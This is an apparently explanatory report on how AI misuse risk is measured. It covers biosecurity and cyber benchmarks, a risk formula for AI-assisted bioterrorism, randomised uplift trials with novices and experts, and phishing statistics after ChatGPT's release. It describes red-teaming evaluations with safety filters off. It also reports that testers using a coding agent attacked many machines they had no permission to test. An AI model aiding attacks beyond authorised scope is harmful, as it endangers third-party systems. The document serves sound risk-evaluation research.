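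Testers have responded with harder tasks. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an OpenAI test in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. Seven academics supplied 21 results they had not yet shared publicly, so the answers are unlikely to have been in the model's training data. However, 21 experiments is a small sample. Another test measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out alone.

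Cyber evaluations have also moved from testing whether models can answer questions towards testing whether they can complete whole operations. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask a chat assistant, such as how to search a Linux machine for stored credentials. The leading models of the time seldom refused and were moderately accurate. None of the questions covered gaining initial access to a network or moving between machines inside it.

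The simulated corporate network described earlier, for example, required a model to complete an entire attack. If the evaluators made only ten attempts with each model, Kimi K3's single success is a rough guide to its ability. A model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would have one success or none in about 15 per cent of ten-attempt tests.

### What makes a score evidence of harm

A high score is evidence that access would cause harm only if the task is a bottleneck for attackers, a person can get the model to use that ability, and that person has no other equally good source of help.

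Phishing shows why the bottleneck matters. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in 2023, even though ChatGPT had appeared in late 2022 and language models write fluent fraudulent emails at almost no cost. An industry group that counts phishing attacks recorded a sudden drop that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a service offering free web addresses. If attackers were short of web addresses, better prose would not have helped them much. Tests of persuasive writing may even measure the wrong skill. The researcher Cormac Herley has argued that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible reply. Lukošiūtė and Swanda admit that slow adoption could also explain the figures.

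A test score can be too high because getting help from a model is harder for a novice than for a tester. The tester starts with a well-posed question and knows the answer, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and notice when the reply is wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that mid-2025 models often gave novices incorrect advice in a laboratory trial. A score can also be too low, because determined attackers may connect the model to better tools than the testers did. *ABC-Bench* (2026) therefore recommends testing models as agents with tools. It also recommends choosing tasks that match the successive steps of an attack and specifying exactly who the human comparison group was.

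Sources as capable as the models in the 2025 virology results are now common. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) finds that Code World Model, an open-weight model from Meta, scores about as well as experts on both the virology and the pathogen test, and no higher than other open models. An attacker refused by a closed model of similar ability could download one of these instead. Reflection relied on a comparison with similar open-weight models when it rated Beam's risks "Limited". That comparison is reasonable for a single release, but the baseline shifts as new models come out, which lets small risks add up. It also doesn't apply to a closed model that is much more capable than any open one.

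### The critique of cyber scores, and a reply

Lukošiūtė and Swanda object that researchers present success on a benchmark as direct evidence of risk. A conventional risk assessment identifies a hazard, estimates how often it will occur, and estimates the damage. Choosing a benchmark identifies the hazard, and the score helps estimate the frequency, because attackers are more likely to use a tool that works. But adoption also depends on whether the tool saves money, lets attackers hit more targets at once, needs little expertise, and gets past existing defences. The damage depends on who adopts the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many more people become attackers because of it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda applied this approach to their own 100 questions and judged the risk from chat assistants to be only moderate, because the assistants gave attackers limited advantages.

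Lukošiūtė and Swanda also compare cyber evaluations with research on "adversarial examples", images altered slightly so that a computer misclassifies them. A 2013 paper on the subject inspired thousands of others. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda knew of attackers who wore a mask to fool a camera, but of no documented case of criminals using the mathematical technique to cause harm in a working system.

That history is a good reason to ask whether attackers want a capability, but attackers have since adopted AI agents, most visibly in the 2025 espionage campaign. The judgment of moderate risk applied to assistants that answer questions, not to agents that do the work. A benchmark still can't measure how many people will use a capability or how much damage they will do.

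A low score on a capability test can be useful even if a high score is ambiguous. A model that cannot explain why a textbook experiment failed is unlikely to guide a novice through a real experiment. This inference holds if the test is easier than the real task and the testers elicited the model's best performance.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a model would greatly help attackers. Every model that would help them passes a certain test, and so do half of the harmless ones. If the model fails, the official can rule out the danger. If it passes, the probability rises to 57 per cent:

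0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 57%

If models improve until 95 per cent of the harmless ones also pass, a pass raises the official's estimate only from 40 per cent to 41. The test then provides almost no evidence, because almost every model passes.

Written biology tests are close to that point if the pass mark is the expert score, since all thirteen models in Reflection's comparison exceeded it. A developer can no longer use such a test to argue that its model knows too little to be dangerous, but a high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous either. Developers can use harder tests to make that argument again until models pass those too. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of how far biosecurity evaluations are from an estimate of real-world risk. Such an estimate requires numbers for every step between a model having a dangerous capability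 and someone dying as a result.

### From capability to expected deaths

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, tries to supply those numbers for one scenario. An individual, or a group of up to five people, makes a known virus and starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. Larger groups, states and non-contagious agents such as anthrax are outside the estimate. Righetti multiplies six factors:

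expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people with the relevant education and enough money.
- L is the share who could make a virus in a proper laboratory.
- O is the share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside one, including the police.
- R is the share of capable people who would try in a given year.
- E is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic.
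- D is the number of deaths if it does.

He estimates the first four factors separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, for science and engineering graduates, and for others. The table gives his central values today and, after the arrow, in a future where AI coaches people in both laboratory work and planning. The bottom row is the product of the four factors above it.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
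| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Practical success (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million per year (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of a release | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% |

Summed across the groups, the yearly chance of a release is about 0.8 per cent today and 5.7 per cent with AI coaching. Righetti puts E at 20 per cent, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.16 per cent today and 1.1 per cent with AI coaching. His own figures, from simulations that draw each factor at random from its plausible range, are 0.15 per cent (90 per cent range 0.02 to 1.4) and 1.05 per cent (0.15 to 12.75). With D at 2.5 million, he estimates 2,000 expected deaths a year today (146 to 35,000) and 14,000 with AI coaching (about 1,000 to 305,000).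 Valuing the additional 12,000 deaths at $8.75 million each gives a loss of roughly $100 billion a year. If AI also helped people find more dangerous viruses, his estimate would rise to 52,000 deaths.

Righetti defines the laboratory threshold by a randomised trial in which AI enables ten more in every hundred science graduates to produce an influenza virus within three months. Nobody has observed an effect that large. He defines the planning threshold by a panel's ratings of attack plans. His calculation therefore shows what such results would imply. The formula does not include virology test scores, so a developer with only a benchmark score would still have to guess L.

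The three-month limit matters because most would-be attackers give up. Righetti estimates that 32 per cent of those who put in a month's work would continue for three months and only 8 per cent for a year. The median forecaster in an earlier survey gave science graduates a 0.8 per cent chance of success after three months and a 7 per cent chance after a year. A model that helped only the most persistent attackers would add little to the total.

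### What drives the estimate

Laboratory success accounts for most of the increase. Raising only L for science graduates, from 1 to 11 per cent, takes the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.16 to 0.47 per cent. Righetti assumes that AI would help the other two groups as well, which raises the chance to 0.69 per cent. He also assumes that more people would try once they expected to succeed, which brings it to 1.1 per cent. A trial that met his laboratory threshold would therefore establish only about a third of the increase, and the rest would still depend on his judgement about people outside the trial and about motives.

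Motive also accounts for much of the uncertainty. Biology PhDs contribute about three-quarters of today's risk in this calculation, and Righetti thinks that anywhere from 0.03 to 3 in a million capable PhDs might try each year. Varying that number across its range changes the yearly chance of an epidemic from about 0.05 to 1.2 per cent, which is nearly his whole published range. He had little evidence for the estimate. He judged that the public record contained about two comparable cases in thirty years, and he used attempts to assassinate American presidents as a comparison. Better virology tests would not narrow the range for motive. The death toll of an epidemic, which he puts between 100,000 and 10 million, adds uncertainty to the final figure.

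The headline numbers may also be too low for the expected-cost rule described earlier. That rule uses the average loss, but 2,000 deaths is the median of Righetti's simulations, and a few very bad outcomes pull the average higher. If the results are roughly log-normal, a distribution with a long upper tail, his range implies an average about four times the median, or 8,000 deaths a year before any help from AI.

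Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, reviewed the estimates in spring 2025. With AI coaching, their combined median for the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, and for deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. The experts' own median rose from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent for the chance of an epidemic, but only from 5,000 to 7,000 for deaths. The medians were taken separately for each question, so they need not multiply together. The superforecasters thought people in every group were somewhat more likely to try than Righetti had estimated, and their range for science graduates was about three times higher than his. Both groups of reviewers expected the least educated attackers to do worse outside the laboratory, and thought the chance of an epidemic would depend on who made the virus.

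The similar medians are weaker support than they seem, because reviewers read Righetti's draft, including his numbers, before giving their own. The experts were also a convenience sample, although he deliberately included people who disagreed. Some individuals' 90 per cent ranges did not overlap, and one reviewer did not believe AI would solve a lone attacker's technical problems at all.

### Fixing the criteria before the test

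Righetti's planning threshold needs a study that compares people with and without a model. In July 2026, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, proposed rules for such studies and tried them out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Under these rules, testers would have to specify in advance who counts as a non-expert, what attack the study covers and how much improvement matters.

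One study collected usable attack plans from 527 non-experts, each assigned a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario. Some wrote plans with a search engine, some with an unreleased AI model, and others wrote one with a search engine and revised it with the model on a second day. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. Under the study's rules, the model provides "material uplift" only if it improves some measure of plan quality by at least a tenth of the scale and the improvement is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This has to hold both for writing plans and for revising them.

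Specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69 per cent of the chemical cases they assessed, 68 per cent of the radiological, 26 per cent of the nuclear and 19 per cent of the biological. All four figures exceeded the study's 10 per cent threshold for expert instruction, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. In the chemical cases, a test of the model alone would have shown expert-level advice, while the comparison with a search engine showed no material uplift. Amazon added training and filters aimed at the radiological problem, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

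The strict rule reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. The study compared 49 biological plans written with AI and 90 written without it. If the specialists' scores on an eleven-point scale have a standard deviation of two points and the correction covers twenty comparisons, the study would detect a true improvement of one point only about 40 per cent of the time. The model may therefore have helped even though the study found "no material uplift".

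The revision test also has no proper control group. Participants who used only a search engine did not return for a second day, so a better second draft could be due to the model or to the extra time. The threshold also requires improvement in the first drafts, so extra time alone cannot trigger it. Nobody carried out the plans, and the design cannot make up for that. On average, the specialists gave the AI-assisted radiological plans at least a 21 per cent chance of causing mass casualties, but they were judging written plans.

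## Controlled trials of what AI access adds to human ability

A model's score on a virology test doesn't measure what people can do with the model. To measure that, researchers have to give the model to some people, withhold it from others, and compare how the two groups perform on the same task. They call this an uplift trial.

The comparison is reliable only if chance decides who gets the model. In the earlier example of a thousand attackers, AI users succeeded more often than non-users even when AI helped nobody. If a researcher had assigned AI by coin toss, each group would have contained about 250 skilled and 250 unskilled people, and both would have succeeded about 17.5 per cent of the time. In the case where AI added ten percentage points to everyone's chances but its users did slightly worse than non-users, coin tosses would have produced success rates of 27.5 per cent with AI and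 17.5 per cent without, a difference equal to AI's actual effect.

Random assignment is unrelated to participants' skill or motives, so the researcher doesn't need to know what the confounders are. Statistical tests account for chance differences between the groups.

A controlled trial can establish whether AI access improves people's ability to do a task, but not whether it would lead more people to attempt an attack or result in more people being hurt. The participants are volunteers doing a harmless task that someone else chose.

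### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest uplift trial yet in a biology laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

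Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a relatively safe virus that cannot replicate on its own. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with a goal for each task but no instructions.

To keep the comparison fair, Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began and blocked AI tools on the internet group's devices and network. Couriers mixed the two groups' samples so that graders could not tell which group a sample came from. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. Another 25 participants left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. Excluding them could have undone the randomisation, for example if frustrated people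 were more likely to quit one group than the other.

The main outcome was success at all three "core" tasks, because someone who fails at any of them cannot make a virus.

| Outcome | Internet and AI models | Internet only |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
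| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The percentages in the top row represent four people with models and five without. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a P value of 0.059. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in their favour about 6 per cent of the time.

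Among people who attended nearly every session, cell culture success was 79.7 per cent with models and 62.5 per cent without, and the P value fell to 0.025. But participants knew their group when they decided whether to keep attending, so this comparison is less protected from confounding. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends a stricter P value threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which neither result meets.

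There were other signs that the models helped. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The model group also finished cell culture about six days sooner. To combine evidence from all five tasks, they fitted a statistical model that assumes the effects of AI on different tasks are related and that some participants are generally more able than others. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helps at all is about 85 per cent. They chose this analysis after discovering how few people had completed the core tasks, so it is weaker evidence than a significant main result would have been.

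The trial measured the effect of access to models, and some participants barely used theirs. Two-fifths of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. Heavier users did not do significantly better at cell culture, but that isn't good evidence that heavier use didn't help, because participants chose how much to use the models and those who were struggling may have asked for the most help. Comparing participants by something they chose themselves reintroduces confounding, even within a randomised trial.

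Most forecasters had expected AI to help much more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of participants would complete the core tasks without models and 27 per cent with them. Virologists were the furthest off, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent, while superforecasters predicted 8 and 16.

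Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. When respondents imagined a future trial in which 25 per cent succeeded with models and 5 per cent without, their median rose to 0.7 per cent. They therefore expected a fivefold increase in ability to roughly double the risk. Risk may rise less than ability partly because the definition includes laboratory accidents, which AI-assisted novices might not affect. The rest of the difference reflects respondents' own judgements about the other factors that separate ability from harm.

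### What the trial could have missed

A trial's statistical power is its probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. With about 75 people per group, they would have had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large. But the tasks proved much harder than pilot tests and experts had suggested, and only nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence.

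With so few completions, the trial could distinguish only a large effect from chance. Given five completions in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13, or 17 per cent of its members, for a statistically significant result at the usual 5 per cent level. That is more than two and a half times the rate without models. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial of this size would detect an effect only 36 per cent of the time if models doubled the odds of completion, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, and 73 per cent of the time if they tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17 per cent. A trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubled completion rate.

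Headlines that AI "did not help" therefore went too far. But power describes what a trial is likely to find before its results are known. Once they are known, the confidence interval is more informative. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about 10 percentage points lower with models to about 7 points higher. Righetti's laboratory threshold of ten more successes per hundred science graduates is outside that range. If the core tasks are a fair stand-in, the models of mid-2025 were probably below his threshold, which concerned influenza. Influenza is harder to make, though he allowed three months instead of eight weeks.

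The trial is much less informative about relative effects. The interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so access to the models could have cut the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by about 2.6.

### Wrong advice and newer models

The disappointing result has two main possible explanations. Laboratory work may depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that text conveys badly. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, a model with more biological knowledge may not help novices much more. Alternatively, the models of mid-2025 may have given bad advice, in which case better models should help.

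Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, read the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They focused on cloning, the one task in which the model group had done slightly worse. Participants first had to choose the right components, which they could do entirely at a computer, before starting the hands-on work. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so most failures seemed to happen during the hands-on work.

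However, many of the 56 had requested a mixture of right and wrong components. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 people left with a workable plan, 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was up to 41 per cent, about twice what the original records implied. Rodriguez and colleagues traced many of the failures to incorrect advice from the models. They found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and that newer models handle badly written questions better.

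If the 31 people with unworkable plans had received correct advice and then succeeded at the 41 per cent rate, about 25 of the model group's 77 members (32 per cent) would have completed the cloning task, compared with the 18 per cent who did so in the internet group. This estimate is generous, because the people who made a workable plan despite bad advice may also have been the most capable in the laboratory. The reanalysis makes it risky to cite the 2025 trial as reassurance about current models. It does not show that novices using those models would succeed, because they need more than correct advice.

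The obvious next step is to repeat the trial. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only 7 per cent of the model group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, but they made that prediction before the reanalysis. No laboratory trial of late-2026 models appears to have come out yet.

The transcripts showed more about why people failed than the main comparison did, and some researchers think uplift studies should be designed entirely around this kind of observation. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory attempted a routine task with harmless bacteria. Three of the five with an OpenAI model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If the model had no effect, a difference at least that large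 would still occur about a quarter of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people vary too much in aptitude and motivation for statistical power to be a sensible goal, and that researchers should instead record in detail where participants get stuck. In early sessions, for instance, the model's instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

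Observation of this kind can identify what to fix or restrict, but it cannot replace a comparison between groups. Transcripts from the Active Site trial show many people receiving bad advice from the models, yet the model group did about as well at cloning as the internet group, which received no AI advice. Without the internet group, readers of the transcripts could easily conclude that the models had held people back. Researchers can collect both kinds of evidence from the same trial, as Active Site did.

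### Tasks at a computer

Novices gained far more from AI when they could do the whole task at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy about 3.5-fold, from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is the odds ratio (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), not the ratio of accuracies. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5 per cent without models and 28 per cent with them, which was higher than the average virologist's score.

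The novices used much the same models as Active Site's participants, so the difference between the two results probably comes mainly from the tasks. A model can supply the answer to a written question, but in a laboratory the user also has to recognise a good answer, put it into practice, and notice when something has gone wrong.

This study was a weaker experiment than Active Site's. The many answers to its written questions came from only ten people, all without scientific backgrounds, who alternated between working with and without models. The researchers also could not rule out that participants used AI when they weren't supposed to. These flaws are unlikely to explain all of the measured effect, because it is so large, but they make its exact size uncertain.

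Access made little difference on one long virology problem, where novices scored 53 per cent with models and 58 per cent without. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so the control group did not have to find it. An error in the instructions to participants complicates the comparison, but the result suggests that much of a model's value to novices lies in finding the right information. If so, a trial will measure less uplift when the control group is given good sources than when it has to search for them online.

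The models often did better alone than novices did when using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49 per cent by itself, while novices with access to several models scored 25 per cent. A test of the model alone would therefore overstate what these novices could do with it. The gap may not reduce the risk, though, if a user can hand the whole task over to the model.

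Earlier trials had found little uplift even on written tasks. In 2024 RAND compared attack plans that people wrote with and without language models and found no significant difference, although the models often refused to help. The same year, OpenAI tested how access to a version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards affected the performance of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on biological planning tasks. Access raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Those models are now several generations old, so the two studies are mainly useful for showing how quickly results can change.

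Computer security has produced the clearest result of any uplift trial so far. Organisations hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with penetration testing experience and matched them into 20 pairs, mainly by how much experience they had. They randomly gave one person in each pair a coding agent running a DeepSeek model, which they chose partly because it seldom refused such work. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same test network.

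Testers earned points for each weakness they demonstrated, with more for serious ones. Those with the model averaged 66 points and those without averaged 27. The person with the model scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, and a split at least that uneven would occur only about four times in 10,000 if the model made no difference. Thirteen of the 20 assisted testers found a weakness inside the internal network, compared with three of the 20 unassisted ones. Forty people were enough to detect the effect because it was large and success was not rare. Matching also helped by removing some of the variation in skill, which was large enough that someone without the model got the highest score, 158.

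Yu and colleagues also let the same agent attack the network without a human. It scored 76, more than the average assisted tester, but never got into the internal network. A test of the model alone would have shown that it could find many weaknesses, but not that it would help people get so much further into the network.

The trial also showed that legitimate users can be a danger. Fifteen of the 20 people with the model attacked machines they did not have permission to test, compared with two of the 20 without it. The group with the model made 505 such attempts, compared with eight in the other group, although four people made most of the 505. Checking only that users are legitimate professionals would not have prevented these attempts.

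The participants already had experience, so the trial does not show what a beginner could do. Evidence about beginners is limited. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), one novice with an AI hacking tool attempted a competition that 29 people had entered the year before. With only one participant, the study cannot separate the tool's effect from that person's own talent.

### Trials with experts

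Anthropic has run several small trials with scientists and reported them in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. In one trial, reported in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons each had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined it.

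The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and none wrote a complete procedure. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable. According to Anthropic, they did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet. The model working alone averaged 4.0, so the biologists did not clearly improve on it.

Comparisons between models are less reliable. Ten biologists who used the older Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while ten who had used its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial averaged 5.6. This may not mean that Opus 4.6 was a worse assistant. The Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three, and with ten people in each group the difference could also be due to chance.

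In June 2026 Anthropic reported a trial of Mythos 5 in which seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. It also ran an exercise to see whether the model could make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. Six teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, were given Mythos 5 and 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists, and two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist outperformed every team that had one.

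Anthropic took this as a sign that access to Mythos 5 had removed the specialists' advantage. But every team had the model, so the exercise could not show whether specialists would have won without it. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but there was no control group to measure this. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead, though graders could not reliably tell the specialist teams from the others. Rankings of five or six teams can easily change by chance.

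The same system card, published in September 2026, reported that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 were more likely to catch its errors. An expert may therefore gain more from a model than a novice, even though the novice has more to learn. Two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third rated it no better than a simple web search. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably could not replace world-leading weapons expertise. But it objected that this conclusion depended heavily on the opinions of very few experts, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its biological and chemical findings.

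All these exercises ended with a written plan. By mid-2026, no published trial had measured what AI adds to an expert's work in the laboratory, although experts are the people most likely to be able to follow a model's advice there.

### Which people to study

Some critics of the Active Site trial argue that novices are the wrong people to test. Someone with partial training knows what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so better models should help that person first. By the time a trial shows that novices can succeed, models may have been useful to trained attackers for years. Past attackers also tended to have training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees in science, and a senior American biodefence researcher probably carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001.

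The case for studying novices is that there are so many of them. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a huge scale, a population of 300 million would contain 300 such people. If that population included 200,000 biologists with doctorates, the same rate would give an average of 0.2 such people among them.

Righetti estimates that biologists with doctorates account for most of today's risk, but that AI coaching adds about five times as much to science graduates' contribution as to the biologists'. If he is right, researchers can learn more about who is dangerous now from trials with experts, and more about how much risk AI could add from trials with science graduates. However, his estimate for graduates assumes that AI would help them far more than it helped Active Site's participants.

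Experts are harder to study because they differ so much. A researcher can randomly divide 150 beginners and expect similar groups, but a trial with ten virologists might put the two best in the same group. One solution is a crossover trial, in which each expert does two comparable tasks, one with the model and one without, and half of them start with the model. Researchers can then compare each expert's performance with and without the model. But what experts learn in the first task may help them in the second.

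Volunteers in any trial differ from attackers. Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, while a determined attacker might persist for a year and become much better at using AI. The trial also provided a laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to obtain without arousing suspicion. These differences affect people with and without AI access, so they could make the measured uplift either too large or too small.

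Participants in the trial could read online forums but could not post questions, send emails or message anyone. A real attacker without AI could ask people for help, perhaps under a false pretext, so the trial may have exaggerated how much models add to what an attacker could do without them. Participants also got more help than ordinary users of the same models would, because the safety filters were switched off. On the other hand, an attacker could use specialised biology software that the participants did not have.

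Researchers cannot remove all these differences by designing a more realistic trial, because the most realistic trial would be unethical. Active Site needed approval from an ethics board and a biosafety committee even for its relatively safe virus, and safety officers supervised the work. No board would let volunteers try to make or release a dangerous pathogen. Biological trials therefore always use a safer substitute, and researchers must argue separately that success with it would carry over to the dangerous pathogen. This argument is easier to make in computer security, where breaking into a copy of a network takes much the same skills as breaking into the original.

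### Keeping up with new models

Righetti, who helped to run the Active Site trial, wrote in a post for the evaluation organisation METR that it cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he gives for LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions. He considers the need for skilled staff a greater obstacle than money, since four people had to work on the trial for more than a year. Much of the cost is fixed, so adding another model for participants to use is relatively cheap.

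A bigger problem is that trials are slow. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Hong and colleagues gave participants two of the new models as they appeared, one on day 28 and the other on day 35. This kept the trial up to date but changed what "access to AI" meant during the experiment. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends using the same model version throughout, which makes a result easier to interpret but out of date sooner. The full results appeared in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and the reanalysis that explained many of the failures took another nine months.

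Righetti therefore proposes running large trials about every six months, alongside quicker tests of each new model. The trials would show how well the quick tests predict what people can do, and the quick tests would cover the models released in between. Anthropic already tests selectively, and explains in the Mythos 5.1 system card that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. That is reasonable if earlier trials covered equally capable models, but a developer that has tested only written plans has no laboratory result to rely on.

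Righetti also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are necessary, because a filter can take months to develop and refine. His timetable depends on the developer being able to tighten those safeguards after release, which is possible with a closed model if a trial six months later finds a large effect. He thinks a few months of extra risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. With an open-weight model, the trial would have to come before publication, even if that delayed the release by many months.

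## Trends in crime and attacks after models are released

Researchers need records of real attacks to find out whether access to a model leads to more harm, and not just to a greater ability to cause it. The simplest method is to check whether a kind of attack became more common after a model came out. But many other things change in the months around a release, and many of the records come from companies that see only part of the internet.

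### Phishing after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The following October, SlashNext (2023), an email security company, reported that phishing emails had increased by 1,265 per cent between the last quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2023. Its chief executive said such a large rise in the months after ChatGPT's launch was "not a coincidence", according to Security Boulevard's *SlashNext* (2023).

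SlashNext's reported increase of 1,265 per cent means that it detected nearly 14 times as many phishing emails. It counted only attacks that it detected itself, an average of 31,000 a day. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on SlashNext’s 2023 report on phishing* (2023) pointed out that SlashNext did not disclose how many messages it had scanned. Without that number, nobody can tell whether phishing rose or SlashNext scanned more messages. Scanning 14 times as many messages by the end of the period would have produced about the same increase even if criminals had changed nothing.

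The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, recorded no such rise. It counts phishing websites, using reports from its members and the public. In APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2022*, the monthly totals are 440,508 for October, 450,390 for November and 459,139 for December, so the first month of ChatGPT looks much like the two before it. The quarterly totals went up and then down:

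| Quarter | Phishing attacks recorded by APWG |
| :--- | ---: |
| October–December 2022 | 1,350,037 |
| January–March 2023 | 1,624,144 |
| April–June 2023 | 1,286,208 |
| July–September 2023 | 999,956 |
| October–December 2023 | 1,077,501 |

APWG's figure fell by 26 per cent over the period in which SlashNext's rose nearly 14-fold. Part of the fall was unrelated to AI. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2023* (2024) attributes it partly to Freenom, a free web-address service that stopped new registrations in January 2023. Criminals had used up their stock of its addresses by the middle of the year. In past years, 14 per cent of phishing attacks had used Freenom addresses. If that share still held, losing them would explain about 230,000 of the fall of 624,000 attacks between the first and third quarters.

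SlashNext and APWG could both be right, because APWG counts a website once however many emails advertise it. SlashNext also found that 68 per cent of phishing emails were plain-text attempts to trick organisations out of money or information, and many of these need no website. But if chatbots had helped criminals write many more messages, they would probably have used more subject lines too. The sum of APWG's monthly counts of distinct subject lines fell 63 per cent, from 252,823 in the last quarter of 2022 to 94,012 in APWG's third quarter of 2023. These counts are incomplete, since mail systems sometimes stop people from forwarding phishing emails to APWG.

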